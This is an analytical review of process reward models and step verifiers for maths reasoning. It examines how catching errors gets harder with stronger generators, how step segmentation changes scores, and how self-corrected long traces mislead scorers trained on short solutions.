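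Llama-3.1-8B starts correctly, listing the possible cases and stating that a 2 and an odd prime give an odd sum. It then adds up the probabilities of all the cases, including that one, gets 1, and concludes that the sum can never be odd. GPT-4o makes its mistake early, stating that both numbers must be odd because there is only one even prime, although both people can choose the 2. The rest of its solution follows correctly from that mistake, counting 25 favourable outcomes out of 36 and giving the answer 25/36.

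Qwen2.5-72B rejected Llama's solution and accepted GPT-4o's. It evidently could solve the problem, because it worked out the answer, 13/18, while checking Llama's solution, but it didn't work out the answer when checking GPT-4o's.

Unlike Llama's mistake, which conflicts with text a few lines above it, GPT-4o's mistake doesn't conflict with anything else in its solution. A step scorer has to detect the missing case at the line where GPT-4o rules it out, because every later line follows from the ones before.

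A scorer that learned from weak models' solutions may have learned to recognise the visible kind of mistake and little else. Let v be the share of wrong steps with a visible fault, and let c_v and c_h be the scorer's catch rates on visible and hidden mistakes. Its overall catch rate is

$$c = v\,c_v + (1-v)\,c_h$$

Suppose 80% of the wrong steps in the training set have a visible fault, and the scorer catches 90% of those and 20% of the rest, or 76% overall. If only 20% of a stronger model's wrong steps have a visible fault, the same scorer catches 34%. More training on the same data would help little, because only a fifth of the wrong steps in that data have hidden faults.

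### Fifteen models checking one another

Zhou and colleagues tested whether this happens in general. They had 14 open models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and GPT-4o each write solutions and check the solutions from all the models, including their own. The main test set had 2,347 maths problems from eight benchmarks, ranging from grade-school exercises to competition exams. Each model wrote 64 solutions to each problem, and a solution counted as correct if its final answer was correct.

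For each pairing, they report the catch rate, which they call the true negative rate, and the true positive rate, the share of correct solutions that the checking model accepts. As the generators got stronger, the true positive rate, already high, rose slightly, while the catch rate fell steeply. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong solutions but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. Nearly all the checking models showed the same trend, and it also appeared in tests on general-knowledge questions and on reasoning problems in ordinary language.

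Zhou and colleagues computed catch rates on the same problems for every generator. They kept only problems on which every generator had produced at least one wrong solution, and drew one wrong solution per generator for each problem. They repeated the draw eight times and averaged the results. The fall in the catch rate therefore can't come from strong models making their mistakes on different problems.

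A separate analysis grouped problems by how hard they were for each generator, and the catch rate was still lower for stronger generators. This is evidence against the objection that a weak model's mistakes are easier to catch because problems that defeat a strong model are far too hard for a weak one, which then writes nonsense. Difficulty by itself had no consistent effect on the catch rate of ordinary instruction-tuned models, though two reasoning models caught more mistakes on easier problems.

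Difficulty did affect how often verifiers accepted correct solutions. In this study, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly solved the puzzle about Alice's and Bob's bags, the same puzzle for which the scorer in *Let's Verify Step by Step* accepted a faulty solution. GPT-4o rejected the correct solution because it had worked out a wrong answer itself. When GPT-4o rejected correct solutions to hard problems, it made this kind of mistake 39% of the time.

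Errors in the answer keys could explain part of the fall in the detection rate, but not most of it. If the key is wrong, a strong model's right answer counts as a mistake, and a checking model that accepts it is counted as missing one. If Qwen2.5-72B really caught 68% of Qwen3-32B's mistakes and wrongly rejected 5% of its right solutions, about 81% of the supposed mistakes would have to be right answers for the measured rate to come out at 17%. That is hard to believe across eight benchmarks. The two Qwen models might also share blind spots, but the trend held for checking models from other families too.

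To find out why the catch rate fell, the team used GPT-4.1-mini to count surface-level errors in 98,782 wrong solutions. These errors included self-contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or elementary facts, and missing final answers. They became less common as the generators got stronger, which is consistent with the example of the two prime-number solutions.

This is weaker evidence than the grid, because two quantities that both change with a model's ability needn't be cause and effect. A more direct test would take one generator's wrong solutions and compare the catch rates for those with and without a surface error. GPT-4.1-mini is also a language model checking solutions, so it may overlook slips in polished text for the same reason the others do. The experiment also did not control how the solutions were written. GPT-4o's solution to the prime problem is a numbered list with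 bold headings, and Llama's is looser, so layout might have contributed to the different verdicts.

The checking models in the grid were general language models prompted to write an assessment of the whole solution and end with a verdict. None was a step scorer, so applying the result to step scorers is an inference, though a plausible one. A step scorer can't work through a problem in writing before it answers, so it has fewer ways to find a missing case. But it has trained on labelled mistakes, and if those included enough hidden ones, it might do better than a prompted model of the same size.

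The fall in the catch rate also limits how much checking can improve accuracy. Zhou and colleagues discarded every solution that GPT-4o rejected and measured the accuracy of the rest. On 181 fairly easy problems, this narrowed the accuracy gap between Google's Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5. The gains were largest for weak to middling generators. For the strongest generators, GPT-4o was little better at checking than a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, because both missed most of the mistakes.

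### Step scorers on frontier models' proofs

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested step scorers on solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which were among the leading models of 2025. They gave the models 80 recent olympiad problems and asked for proofs in explicit steps. After they dropped badly formatted answers, 200 solutions with 1,860 steps remained. Mathematically trained annotators graded every step, spending an average of 90 minutes on each solution before review. They judged 58% of the steps correct, but only 42 of the 200 solutions correct throughout.

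The table gives results for six openly released process reward models, with GPT-5 as a prompted checker for comparison. The team tuned a cut-off for each scorer and counted any step that scored below it as flagged. The last column shows the share of flawed solutions in which the first flagged step was the true first error.

| Checker | Right steps passed | Wrong steps caught | First error located |
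|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 89.5% | 22.1% | 28.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 87.1% | 28.0% | 25.6% |
| UniversalPRM 7B | 80.0% | 48.4% | 24.4% |
| ReasonFlux 7B | 93.5% | 12.7% | 18.3% |
| Skywork 7B | 51.6% | 25.5% | 5.5% |
| Skywork 1.5B | 74.5% | 7.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 94.4% | 78.7% | 62.7% |

The large Qwen scorer missed more than three quarters of the incorrect steps. It flagged at least one step in 78% of the flawed solutions, but in most of those its first flag was misplaced. It also flagged at least one step in 44% of the correct solutions. Both Skywork scorers flagged correct steps more often than incorrect ones. This could happen if their scores tended to rise through a proof, since most incorrect steps come late.

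These rates are less precise than they look. The printed percentages for the Qwen scorers are consistent with a sample of 82 flawed and 18 correct solutions, about half of the full set. If that was the sample, the 72-billion-parameter scorer located the first error in 23 solutions and the 7-billion-parameter one in 21, a difference too small to rank them.

The catch rates also depend on a strict grading rule. Pandit and colleagues count every step that builds on an earlier mistake as wrong, even if its own logic is sound. The Qwen scorers were trained with first-error labels, so they weren't trained to grade such steps. But they also did badly at locating the first error, a task the rule doesn't affect.

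ProcessBench is the natural comparison for judging how much of this is due to the strength of the generators. It has 3,400 solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level collections, and people marked the first wrong step in each flawed solution. The large Qwen scorer's F1 score was 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*. But ProcessBench has easier problems, weaker generators, mostly short final answers and a more lenient standard of proof, so the 41-point drop reflects several differences at once. Problem difficulty alone could account for much of it. The scorer that Zhang and colleagues trained on Monte Carlo labels did far worse on ProcessBench's olympiad-level problems than on its grade-school ones.

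Llama-3.3-70B, a prompted model, dropped even more, from 58.0 on ProcessBench to 2.5 on *Hard2Verify*, because it accepted almost everything. It wasn't trained as a step scorer, so a mismatch between scorer training data and the new solutions can't explain the drop. The Qwen scorer's drop may also be due more to the harder material than to unfamiliar generating models.

ProcessBench's usual score doesn't isolate the generator's effect either. It averages F1 over the four problem sources, each of which mixes solutions by different models, so it could hide a fall in accuracy on the stronger models' solutions.

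Pandit and colleagues break down results by generator only where GPT-5, Gemini and Claude were prompted to act as checkers. All three caught Claude's mistakes most easily, and Claude was clearly the weakest generator, with 4 fully correct solutions out of 72. However, Gemini's mistakes were the hardest to catch, even though GPT-5 wrote more fully correct solutions. The three models worked from the same pool of problems, but each one's mistakes come only from the problems it failed, so unlike the 15-model grid, this breakdown doesn't hold difficulty fixed.

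The annotators' notes include an example of a hard-to-catch mistake at this level. Gemini made a general claim about an expression but proved it for only one input, and a 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance passed the step without mentioning the gap. As with GPT-4o's missing case, the mistake is an omission.

### A verifier trained on PRM800K meets proofs

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much the training solutions matter, because it compares two Qwen3-4B verifiers trained in the same way on different data. One was trained on PRM800K and the other on about 10,000 proofs, most of them written by Claude Sonnet 5. Claude wrote each step in both ordinary language and Lean, a formal language that allows proofs to be checked mechanically. The result of checking the Lean version became the label for the ordinary-language version, after a second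 model had tried to filter out failures caused only by syntax.

These verifiers aren't step scorers either. They write out their reasoning and then label each step. Both went through 500 rounds of reinforcement learning, with a reward of

$$r = 0.7\,R_{\text{step}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{verdict}}$$

The second term is 1 if the overall verdict is right and 0 otherwise. For a flawed proof, the first term is the share of right steps that the verifier labels correct, multiplied by the share of wrong steps that it labels incorrect. A verifier that labels every step correct therefore scores zero on a flawed proof. For a sound proof, the first term is 1 only if the verifier labels every step correct.

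| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on PRM800K | Trained on Lean-labelled proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |
| Held-out Lean-labelled proofs | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |

(Each row uses its own measure, so only comparisons within a row mean anything.)

The PRM800K verifier led by 8.1 points on ProcessBench, whose short solutions resemble its training data, but trailed on the other four benchmarks. Training on PRM800K still raised its score on *Hard2Verify* by 26 points. Part of that gain is probably better formatting, because answers that the grading program couldn't read counted as wrong, and a score of 37.1 is below the 50 expected from a coin toss.

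The most discouraging result is on IMO-GradingBench, a set of human-graded proofs of olympiad-level problems. The PRM800K verifier accepted about 79% of the proofs, although only 30% were correct. Its score of 57.0 is the average of its true positive rate and its catch rate. These figures imply that it accepted roughly 89% of the correct proofs and 75% of the flawed ones. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also used it to select from 16 proofs of the same problem, picking at random among those it accepted. This method picked a correct proof 33.2% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice among all 16. With the verifier trained on Lean-labelled proofs, the figure was 35.9%, which is better but still unreliable.

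Not all of this should be attributed to stronger writers, because the problems and the standard for a correct step also change between these benchmarks. In the Lean-labelled data, a true step without adequate justification can count as wrong. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution, whereas *Hard2Verify* is strict about it. A verifier trained to a strict standard should therefore lose points on ProcessBench and gain them on *Hard2Verify*, regardless of who wrote the solutions.

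Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think the difference in standards accounts for most of the ProcessBench gap, but they haven't tested this directly. They report that the number of ProcessBench solutions in which the verifier flagged an error too early rose from 158 to 236 to 379 over three checkpoints of a longer training run. However, the training data changed between the first two checkpoints, which may have contributed to the rise. Bad labels may also explain some of the verifier's strictness. When Claude Opus 5 reviewed 30 steps labelled wrong from each of the two largest classes of mathematical error in the Lean-labelled data, it judged 13 in each class to be sound.

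PRMBench comes closer to separating the kind of mistake from the style of writing. It uses correct solutions from PRM800K into which a language model inserted errors, so most of the text should be familiar to a verifier trained on PRM800K. Yet that training added only 0.8 points. Four commercial models scored between 47 and 49 on the same test, which suggests that a gain of about six points was possible, and the verifier trained on Claude's proofs gained 4.9. Familiar prose was evidently not enough to help the verifier detect unfamiliar mistakes, although inserting the errors may also have changed the wording of those steps.

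## How much do scores depend on where the text is cut into steps?

A step scorer gives a score only at the end of each step, so the segmentation rule determines where in the argument the scorer can flag a mistake. If the rule cuts at every blank line, two models that reason identically but use blank lines differently will get different numbers of scores in different places.

### One solution cut three ways

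In the fraction problem, the denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator and the fraction equals 2/5. A model that likes to set its equations apart might write this correct solution:

> Let the numerator be x. The denominator is 3x − 7, so
>
> x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
>
> Multiplying out gives
>
> 5x = 6x − 14,
>
> and therefore x = 14.

| Where the cuts fall | Resulting steps |
|---|---|
| Blank lines | (1) Let the numerator be x. The denominator is 3x − 7, so (2) x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. (3) Multiplying out gives (4) 5x = 6x − 14, (5) and therefore x = 14. |
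| Ends of sentences | (1) Let the numerator be x. (2) The denominator is 3x − 7, so x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. (3) Multiplying out gives 5x = 6x − 14, and therefore x = 14. |
| Stages of the argument | (1) Let the numerator be x. The denominator is 3x − 7, so x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. (2) Multiplying out gives 5x = 6x − 14, and therefore x = 14. |

Under the blank-line rule, "Multiplying out gives" is a step, although it makes no claim that could be right or wrong. If a scorer was trained only on steps that were complete sentences, its training does little to determine the score it gives such a fragment. Monte Carlo labels can still be computed for fragments, because a completer can try to finish the solution from the middle of a sentence.

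Long steps also make mistakes harder to locate. Suppose the last line reads "x = 7" instead. The solution then has one wrong step out of five, three or two, depending on the splitting rule. In the two-step version, a single low score covers both a correct equation and a wrong conclusion.

Many scorers have a special token at the end of each step, so moving the cuts also changes the network's input.

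### Ten steps or a hundred

Suppose a scorer wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, its errors are independent, and one flagged step is enough to reject a solution. With a for the false-alarm rate per step and T for the number of steps, the chance of rejecting a correct solution is

$$1-(1-a)^T$$

For a solution of 10 steps this is 18%. If a different rule cuts the same text into 100 steps, it is 87%.

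How much the choice of cuts affects the combined score depends on the aggregation rule. In the table below, a correct step scores 0.99, or 0.20 if the scorer raises a false alarm, and the user rejects any solution with a combined score below 0.5.

| Aggregation | Correct solutions rejected, 10 steps | Correct solutions rejected, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 18% | 87% |
| Product | 18% | 100% |
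| Mean | almost none | almost none |
| Last step | 2% | 2% |

The product does worst because it falls as steps are added, even when the scorer makes no mistakes. A hundred scores of 0.99 multiply to 0.37. The mean doesn't penalize correct solutions for having more steps, but finer cuts dilute the effect of a real error. One wrong step with a score of 0.20 lowers the mean by 0.08 in a 10-step solution and by less than 0.01 in a 100-step one. The last step's score doesn't depend directly on the number of cuts, but it reflects a much earlier mistake only if the scorer still lowers the final score for it.

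Cutting a solution into more steps can also make a scorer look better at catching wrong solutions than it is. Suppose one step in a hundred is wrong and the scorer misses it. A 2% false-alarm rate on the other 99 steps will still get the solution rejected 86% of the time. In beam search, the scorer may also discard a partial solution at each cut. If it has a 97% chance of keeping a sound line of reasoning at each cut, it has only a 22% chance of keeping it through fifty cuts.

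The jump from 18% to 87% is this large because of two assumptions. The first is that a short piece of text is as likely to cause a false alarm as a long one. If pieces a tenth as long each had a tenth of the risk, 0.2%, the scorer would reject 18% of the correct solutions under either rule. The second is that false alarms on different pieces are independent. If they all fall on the same few solutions, perhaps because the scorer gives their style low scores, more cuts cause few extra rejections.

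In practice, false alarms seem to cluster somewhat. On the frontier models' proofs in *Hard2Verify*, which average 9.3 steps, the Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter scorer flagged 10.5% of correct steps. If these errors were independent, it would have flagged at least one step in about 64% of correct proofs of average length. It actually flagged 44% of correct proofs, though that figure probably comes from only 18 proofs.

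### A theorem about length

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, turned the compounding argument into a theorem. Let u_t be the true probability that step t is correct, given that all earlier steps are, and let û_t be the scorer's estimate. If both the true and the estimated probability for the whole solution are products over its steps, the scorer's error on a logarithmic scale is a sum:

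$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\log \hat u_t - \log u_t\big)$$

They assume that each term has a variance of at least σ² and that errors at different steps cancel only to a limited extent, which a constant γ measures. The variance of the sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariances between steps, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2] \ge (\sigma^2 - 2\gamma)\,T$$

The expected squared error therefore grows at least in proportion to the number of steps if σ² is larger than 2γ. For example, if σ = 0.1 and γ = 0, the typical error is at least 0.32 for 10 steps, so the estimate is off by a factor of about 1.4. For 100 steps, the typical error is at least 1, a factor of about 2.7.

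The theorem doesn't show what happens when someone cuts the same text into more steps, because it assumes that σ is the same for every T. Under that assumption, a tenth of a step is as hard to judge as a whole one. If the variance per step instead shrank in proportion to the step's length, the bound would stay constant. The proof also assumes that a correct final step implies that all earlier steps were correct, which rules out solutions that go wrong and recover. The contrast with outcome reward models comes partly from another assumption. The theorem for those models gives an error bound that doesn't grow with length, but it assumes that their variance has a limit independent of length.

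Lee and colleagues compared a step scorer with an outcome reward model on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, including law, health and engineering. Llama-3.1-8B wrote the solutions, which were split into steps at blank lines, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model labelled the steps. The team trained both scorers on the same base network, along with versions of each that write a critique before scoring. The step scorer had beaten the outcome model in mathematics, with PRM800K's human labels, but it did no better across the 14 subjects. The outcome model that writes a critique performed best. The ranking was similar when four other models wrote the solutions.

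They then sorted the solutions into eight groups by number of steps. As the number of steps rose, both kinds of step-level model got considerably worse, relative to the outcome models, at telling right answers from wrong ones. All the models judged the same solutions, so harder questions in the long groups can't by themselves explain the widening gap. The solutions also came from the same generator that produced the scorer's training data, so a change of generator isn't responsible either.

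However, this is weak support for the theorem as stated. The experiments take the minimum of the step scores, whereas the proof is about the product. The groups also contain different solutions rather than the same solutions cut in different ways. The labels may be less reliable for long solutions, and the step scorer was highly sensitive to label noise when the team deliberately flipped some of PRM800K's step labels.

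Their second piece of evidence is weaker still. Across 14 subjects, they compared the average number of steps with each model's gain over majority voting. The correlation for the step scorer was −0.058, which is close to zero. With so few subjects, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.53 to be significant at the 5% level. Only the step-level model that writes critiques exceeds that threshold, at −0.608, and Lee and colleagues give another explanation for its trouble. They kept a critique for training only if its verdicts matched the step labels, which removed many long solutions and made the training data much shorter than the test data.

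### One rule, different models

Blank lines mean different things in different models' output. Cochran (2026) ran into this in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* while trying to reproduce another researcher's result. At the end of each step, Cochran samples five short continuations and measures how much their final answers disagree, to see whether falling disagreement predicts a correct solution. This method doesn't use a step scorer, but it still requires splitting the text into steps, and Cochran had registered the rule of splitting at blank lines before running the main experiments.

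Cochran split solutions into steps at blank lines and excluded any problem that yielded fewer than two usable steps. This removed no problems for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, but 185 of 1,319 (14%) for Mistral-7B on GSM8K. Cochran had prompted every model to put each reasoning step on its own line. Mistral did so without leaving blank lines, so a whole solution often counted as one step. Of 100 Mistral solutions that Cochran examined more closely, 14 were unusable when split at blank lines, but all 14 had at least two steps when split at every line break.

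The exclusions are only the extreme cases. The next table shows the median number of steps under each rule and the share of correct solutions that the scorer with a 2% false-alarm rate would reject at those lengths.

| Generating model | Steps, blank lines | Steps, every line break | Rejected, blank lines | Rejected, every line break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 8 | 4% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 25 | 13% | 40% |

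The rejection rates are hypothetical, but Cochran found a similar effect in a real measurement. Solutions passed one of the tests if disagreement among the sampled answers never rose from one step to the next. Like a cutoff on the minimum step score, this test is easier to pass with fewer steps. On GSM8K, 69% of Mistral's solutions passed, compared with 56% of Qwen's and 1.3% of the reasoning model's. The median numbers of measurement points were 3, 5 and 8, respectively. The models differ in other ways too, but Cochran attributes part of Mistral's high pass rate to its short sequences.

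Step counts can vary just as much within one family of solutions. Some of Qwen's solutions to MATH-500 problems had as many as 55 blank-line steps, against a median of 7 or 8. Further training also changes the counts. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that had gone through different kinds of training, mostly meant to shorten their reasoning. With the same procedure for dividing the text into steps, the average solution had 12.7 steps before training, 9.3 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 4.3 after the paper's proposed method. Shorter solutions explain only part of the drop from 9.3 to 4.3, because the number of steps fell by more than half while length fell by only 8% to 31%, depending on the benchmark. If a scorer has a 2% false-alarm rate per step and rejects a solution for any flagged step, going from 12.7 steps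 to 4.3 would reduce the share of correct solutions it rejects from about 23% to about 8%. The scorer could appear to have improved when only the generator had changed.

### What ProcessBench smooths over

ProcessBench removed most of this variation before people labelled the solutions. It replaced the line breaks with spaces and had a language model insert new ones. Annotators then marked the first wrong step in the new layout, which scorers also receive.

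Using a common layout makes ProcessBench fairer in one respect. The position of the first error depends on how the steps are numbered, so without a common layout, a model that writes one long paragraph would be much easier to score than one that breaks after every equation. But a ProcessBench score therefore doesn't measure how well a scorer handles a generator's own line breaks. A scorer could do well on the reformatted steps and poorly on the raw output of the same models, where a fragment like "Multiplying out gives" may count as a step. The benchmark can still reveal trouble with unfamiliar prose, because the wording of the solutions stays the same.

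The layout also differed between subjects when Lee and colleagues measured how well the models tell right solutions from wrong ones. The maths solutions came from ProcessBench, which standardises the layout, while the solutions in the 14 subjects kept Llama's own blank lines. This difference could explain some of the step scorer's lost advantage, in addition to the change of subject and labels.

Yang and colleagues adapted the ProcessBench procedure for training. They object to splitting text at blank lines because it breaks up connected reasoning and gives long solutions so many steps that labelling becomes expensive. Before fine-tuning their Qwen generator on long solutions, they removed the line breaks and had a language model divide the text into self-contained stages, merging closely related steps and limiting the number of steps. The fine-tuned generator marks its own steps as it writes.

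These steps are large, averaging about 340 tokens on GSM8K and 500 on AIME24 (average solution length divided by average number of steps). A scorer trained on one-sentence steps has to give a single score to several paragraphs. Yang and colleagues suggest that this mismatch in the number and size of steps is a main reason scorers trained on older datasets do worse on their generator's solutions, but they don't test it separately from the other differences. They also don't train a second scorer on the same solutions cut at blank lines, so their results don't show how much the model-made steps improved their own scorer.

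### Cutting the same solutions twice

They compare two simple rules for cutting text into steps in their AIME24 test. For each of 30 problems, each scorer chose among ten solutions written by a small reasoning model. One rule cut the text at blank lines, while the other cut it at words that signal a second thought, such as "reconsider", and merged short pieces. The table converts their percentages into numbers of problems.

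| Scorer | Correct choices, reflection words | Correct choices, blank lines |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 11 (36.7%) | 10 (33.3%) |
| Math-Shepherd 7B | 8 (26.7%) | 9 (30.0%) |
| Skywork 7B | 9 (30.0%) | 9 (30.0%) |
| Yang and colleagues' scorer | 16 (53.3%) | 15 (50.0%) |

No scorer's total changed by more than one problem, and the changes went in both directions, which is too little evidence to prefer either rule. The similar totals don't prove that the choices were stable, because a scorer could have picked different solutions to several problems and still had almost the same total.

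The test also leaves out the conditions in which segmentation should matter most. Yang and colleagues rank solutions by the score at the final step. Both segmentation rules end that step at the same word, so the scorer's input is the same except for the markers between steps. The result is mild evidence that moving the markers does little harm to the final score. The test doesn't measure the effect on the minimum or product of the step scores, where false alarms compound, or on the scorer's ability to locate a mistake.

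*StepMathAgent* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of steps more systematically, but with a prompted judge instead of a trained scorer. Five language models wrote 1,000 solutions to 200 problems, and people divided the solutions into steps and graded them. The team then had GPT-4o cut the solutions into about 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 steps and grade each step. As the number of steps rose, GPT-4o's average score first approached the human average and then moved away from it. The team thinks this is because very small steps are harder to judge.

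The scoring formula could cause some of that movement without any change in judgement. For a problem with a numerical answer, a solution earns up to 6 points for the share of earlier steps that are correct and up to 4 for the final answer. A solution with one isolated wrong step and the right answer gets 8 points if it has four steps and 9, after rounding, if it has twelve. The average score can also match the human average even when there are large disagreements about individual solutions.

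The same paper also reports results for grading whole solutions, without cutting them into steps. GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.70 with human scores when it graded whole solutions and 0.51 when it graded step by step. For o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, the correlation was lower for whole solutions (0.62) than for steps (0.71). The prompts and scoring formula also differed between the two methods, so the cuts may not explain either gap.

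## Why do long reasoning traces mislead scorers trained on short solutions?

A long reasoning trace can contain a mistake in the middle and still reach the right answer, however it is divided into steps. This rarely happens in short solutions, because a model that writes them seldom goes back to check its work, and a mistake usually carries through to the answer. A scorer trained on short solutions therefore has few or no examples of a model recovering from a mistake.

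### A mistake that the trace corrects

Suppose a reasoning model attempts the fraction problem, where the right answer is 14:

1. Call the numerator x, so x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
2. Multiplying out gives 5x = 6x − 7.
3. So x = 7.
4. Check: the denominator would be 14, and 7/14 is 1/2. Wait, that is wrong.
5. I forgot to double the 7. It should be 5x = 6x − 14.
6. So x = 14.

Step 2 contains the mistake. Step 3 follows correctly from the wrong equation, step 4 exposes the problem, and steps 5 and 6 put it right. The usual ways of making labels treat this trace very differently (1 means correct, 0 means wrong, and a dash means no label):

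| Step | First-error labelling, later steps dropped | First-error labelling, later steps marked wrong | Hard Monte Carlo labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | – | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | – | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | – | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | – | 0 | 1 |

(The last column assumes a completer that checks its work and finds the mistake in at least one of its tries.)

If the labeller drops the steps after a mistake, the scorer never trains on such steps, so its training doesn't determine how it will score steps 5 and 6. If the labeller marks those steps wrong, training pushes the scorer to give the right answer a low score.

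Monte Carlo labels have the opposite fault, because they give credit to a wrong step that the completer later repairs. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* used a language model to find successful continuations that had corrected the step in question, and stopped counting them as successes. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the completer, this raised the labels' F1 score against PRM800K's human labels from 0.521 to 0.685. A scorer trained on the corrected labels averaged 44.3 on ProcessBench, compared with 30.4 for one trained on the original labels. ProcessBench solutions are short, so the result shows that self-correction makes labels less accurate even for short solutions, but it doesn't show how well the fix works on long traces.

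Monte Carlo labelling also takes a lot of compute when every continuation is long. Yang and colleagues used about 23,000 GPU hours to label roughly a million steps this way.

### Right answers with and without a detour

Yang and colleagues built two sets of solutions to test existing scorers on recoveries. All the solutions reach the right answer, but those in the error-free set have only correct steps, while each one in the reflection set contains a mistake followed by its correction. The table gives the share of solutions each scorer judged correct.

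| Scorer | Error-free set | Reflection set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Skywork 7B | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Math-Shepherd 7B | 0.79 | 0.27 |

The Math-Shepherd scorer rejected nearly three quarters of the solutions that recovered from a mistake, although it also rejected a fifth of the flawless ones.

A scorer that accepted everything would get 1.00 on both sets, so the test measures only false alarms. The Qwen scorer's 0.88 could come from detecting the corrections or from missing the original mistakes. Solutions with a detour are probably also longer, and extra steps give a scorer more chances to raise a false alarm.

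What the drop means depends on how the team turned step scores into a verdict on the solution, which the paper doesn't state. If they used the minimum, a scorer that rightly gave the mistaken step a low score would reject the whole solution, and the rejection would count as an error. If they used the last step's score, as they did for best-of-N, a rejection would mean that the scorer gave the last step a low score because of an earlier mistake that the answer no longer depended on.

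A long trace can also exceed the scorer's context window, so the scorer can't process it all at once. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) notes that most open step scorers have short windows, such as 4,000 tokens, while reasoning models may write 32,000. Even the scorer that Yang and colleagues trained for long traces had a limit of 10,240 tokens in training, and their generator's solutions to AIME24 problems average 12,908.

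### Accepting almost everything, or rejecting most of it

The same team tested scorers on individual steps from 800 solutions by their fine-tuned Qwen generator. They labeled the steps by combining o1's verdicts with human annotation. In the table, precision is the share of accepted steps that are correct, and recall is the share of correct steps the scorer accepts. The last column is calculated from those two figures, assuming 60% of all steps are correct.

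| Scorer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Wrong steps accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by the team on PRM800K | 0.640 | 0.963 | 0.758 | 81% |
| Trained by the team on Math-Shepherd data | 0.613 | 0.994 | 0.758 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.634 | 0.972 | 0.768 | 84% |
| Math-Shepherd 7B, as released | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.523 | 9% |
| Skywork 7B | 0.936 | 0.351 | 0.512 | 4% |
| The team's own scorer | 0.850 | 0.806 | 0.828 | 21% |

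The first three scorers accept nearly every step, right or wrong. Math-Shepherd and Skywork reject almost two thirds of the correct ones.

The 60% share of correct steps is a guess, but the true share can't be much higher. A scorer can accept 99.4% of correct steps with a precision of 0.613 only if at most about 61% of all steps are correct. At 60%, accepting every step would give an F1 of 0.75. The first three scorers therefore barely improve on accepting everything, even though their F1 is much higher than Skywork's.

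The two scorers trained on the Math-Shepherd data fail in opposite directions, so the training solutions can't be the whole explanation. The underlying networks and the cut-off may also matter. In best-of-N selection, which needs no cut-off, the two perform similarly: given 64 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, the strict scorer chose a correct one for 77.8% of problems, only two points more than the lenient scorer.

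### Labels that allow for a recovery

Yang and colleagues replaced first-error labelling with two rules for the steps after a mistake. Under error propagation, a step is wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake without correcting it or starting a new approach. Under error cessation, a step is correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach.

In the invented trace, steps 2 and 3 are wrong under these rules and steps 5 and 6 are correct. Step 4 is debatable because it exposes the mistake but doesn't yet fix it. To apply the rules at scale, the team put them in a prompt for a language-model judge. The judge also receives the reference answer and marks the final step by whether its answer matches the reference.

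The paper's appendix shows a real trace with its labels. The problem is to find which of five runners had the second-highest average speed, given their distances and times. In step 5, the model writes Briana's speed as 4/2.5 = 0.625, but 0.625 is the value of 2.5/4. It ranks the runners using that figure in steps 6 and 7. In step 8, it writes "Wait, let's recheck", divides 2.5 by 4, gets 0.625 again and declares the calculations correct. It corrects the speed to 1.6 in step 9. The judge marked steps 1 to 4 correct, steps 5 to 8 wrong, and steps 9 to 11 correct. First-error labelling would have kept only steps 1 to 5 and discarded the three correct steps at the end.

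Step 8 also shows why a scorer can't rely on the word "wait". It announces a check and then repeats the mistake.

The scorer trained with these labels had the best F1 in the table, 0.828. However, the test solutions came from the same generator as its training data and had the same kind of segmentation, and the test labels followed the same rules as its training labels. Some of its lead over the other scorers may come from better agreement with those rules.

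Final answers can be checked without relying on the rules. Choosing among 64 solutions per problem, the scorer picked a correct one for 81.6% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 77.8% for the next best scorer. On AIME24 it tied with the released Math-Shepherd scorer at 8 problems out of 30. Its lead over the average of the other scorers grew from 0.4 points on GSM8K, where solutions contained an average of 2.5 reflection words, to 8.0 points on AIME24, where they contained 12. This increase would be expected if the rules help with second thoughts. However, GSM8K leaves little room for improvement because most scorers already get about 95%, and 8 points on AIME24 is between two and three problems.

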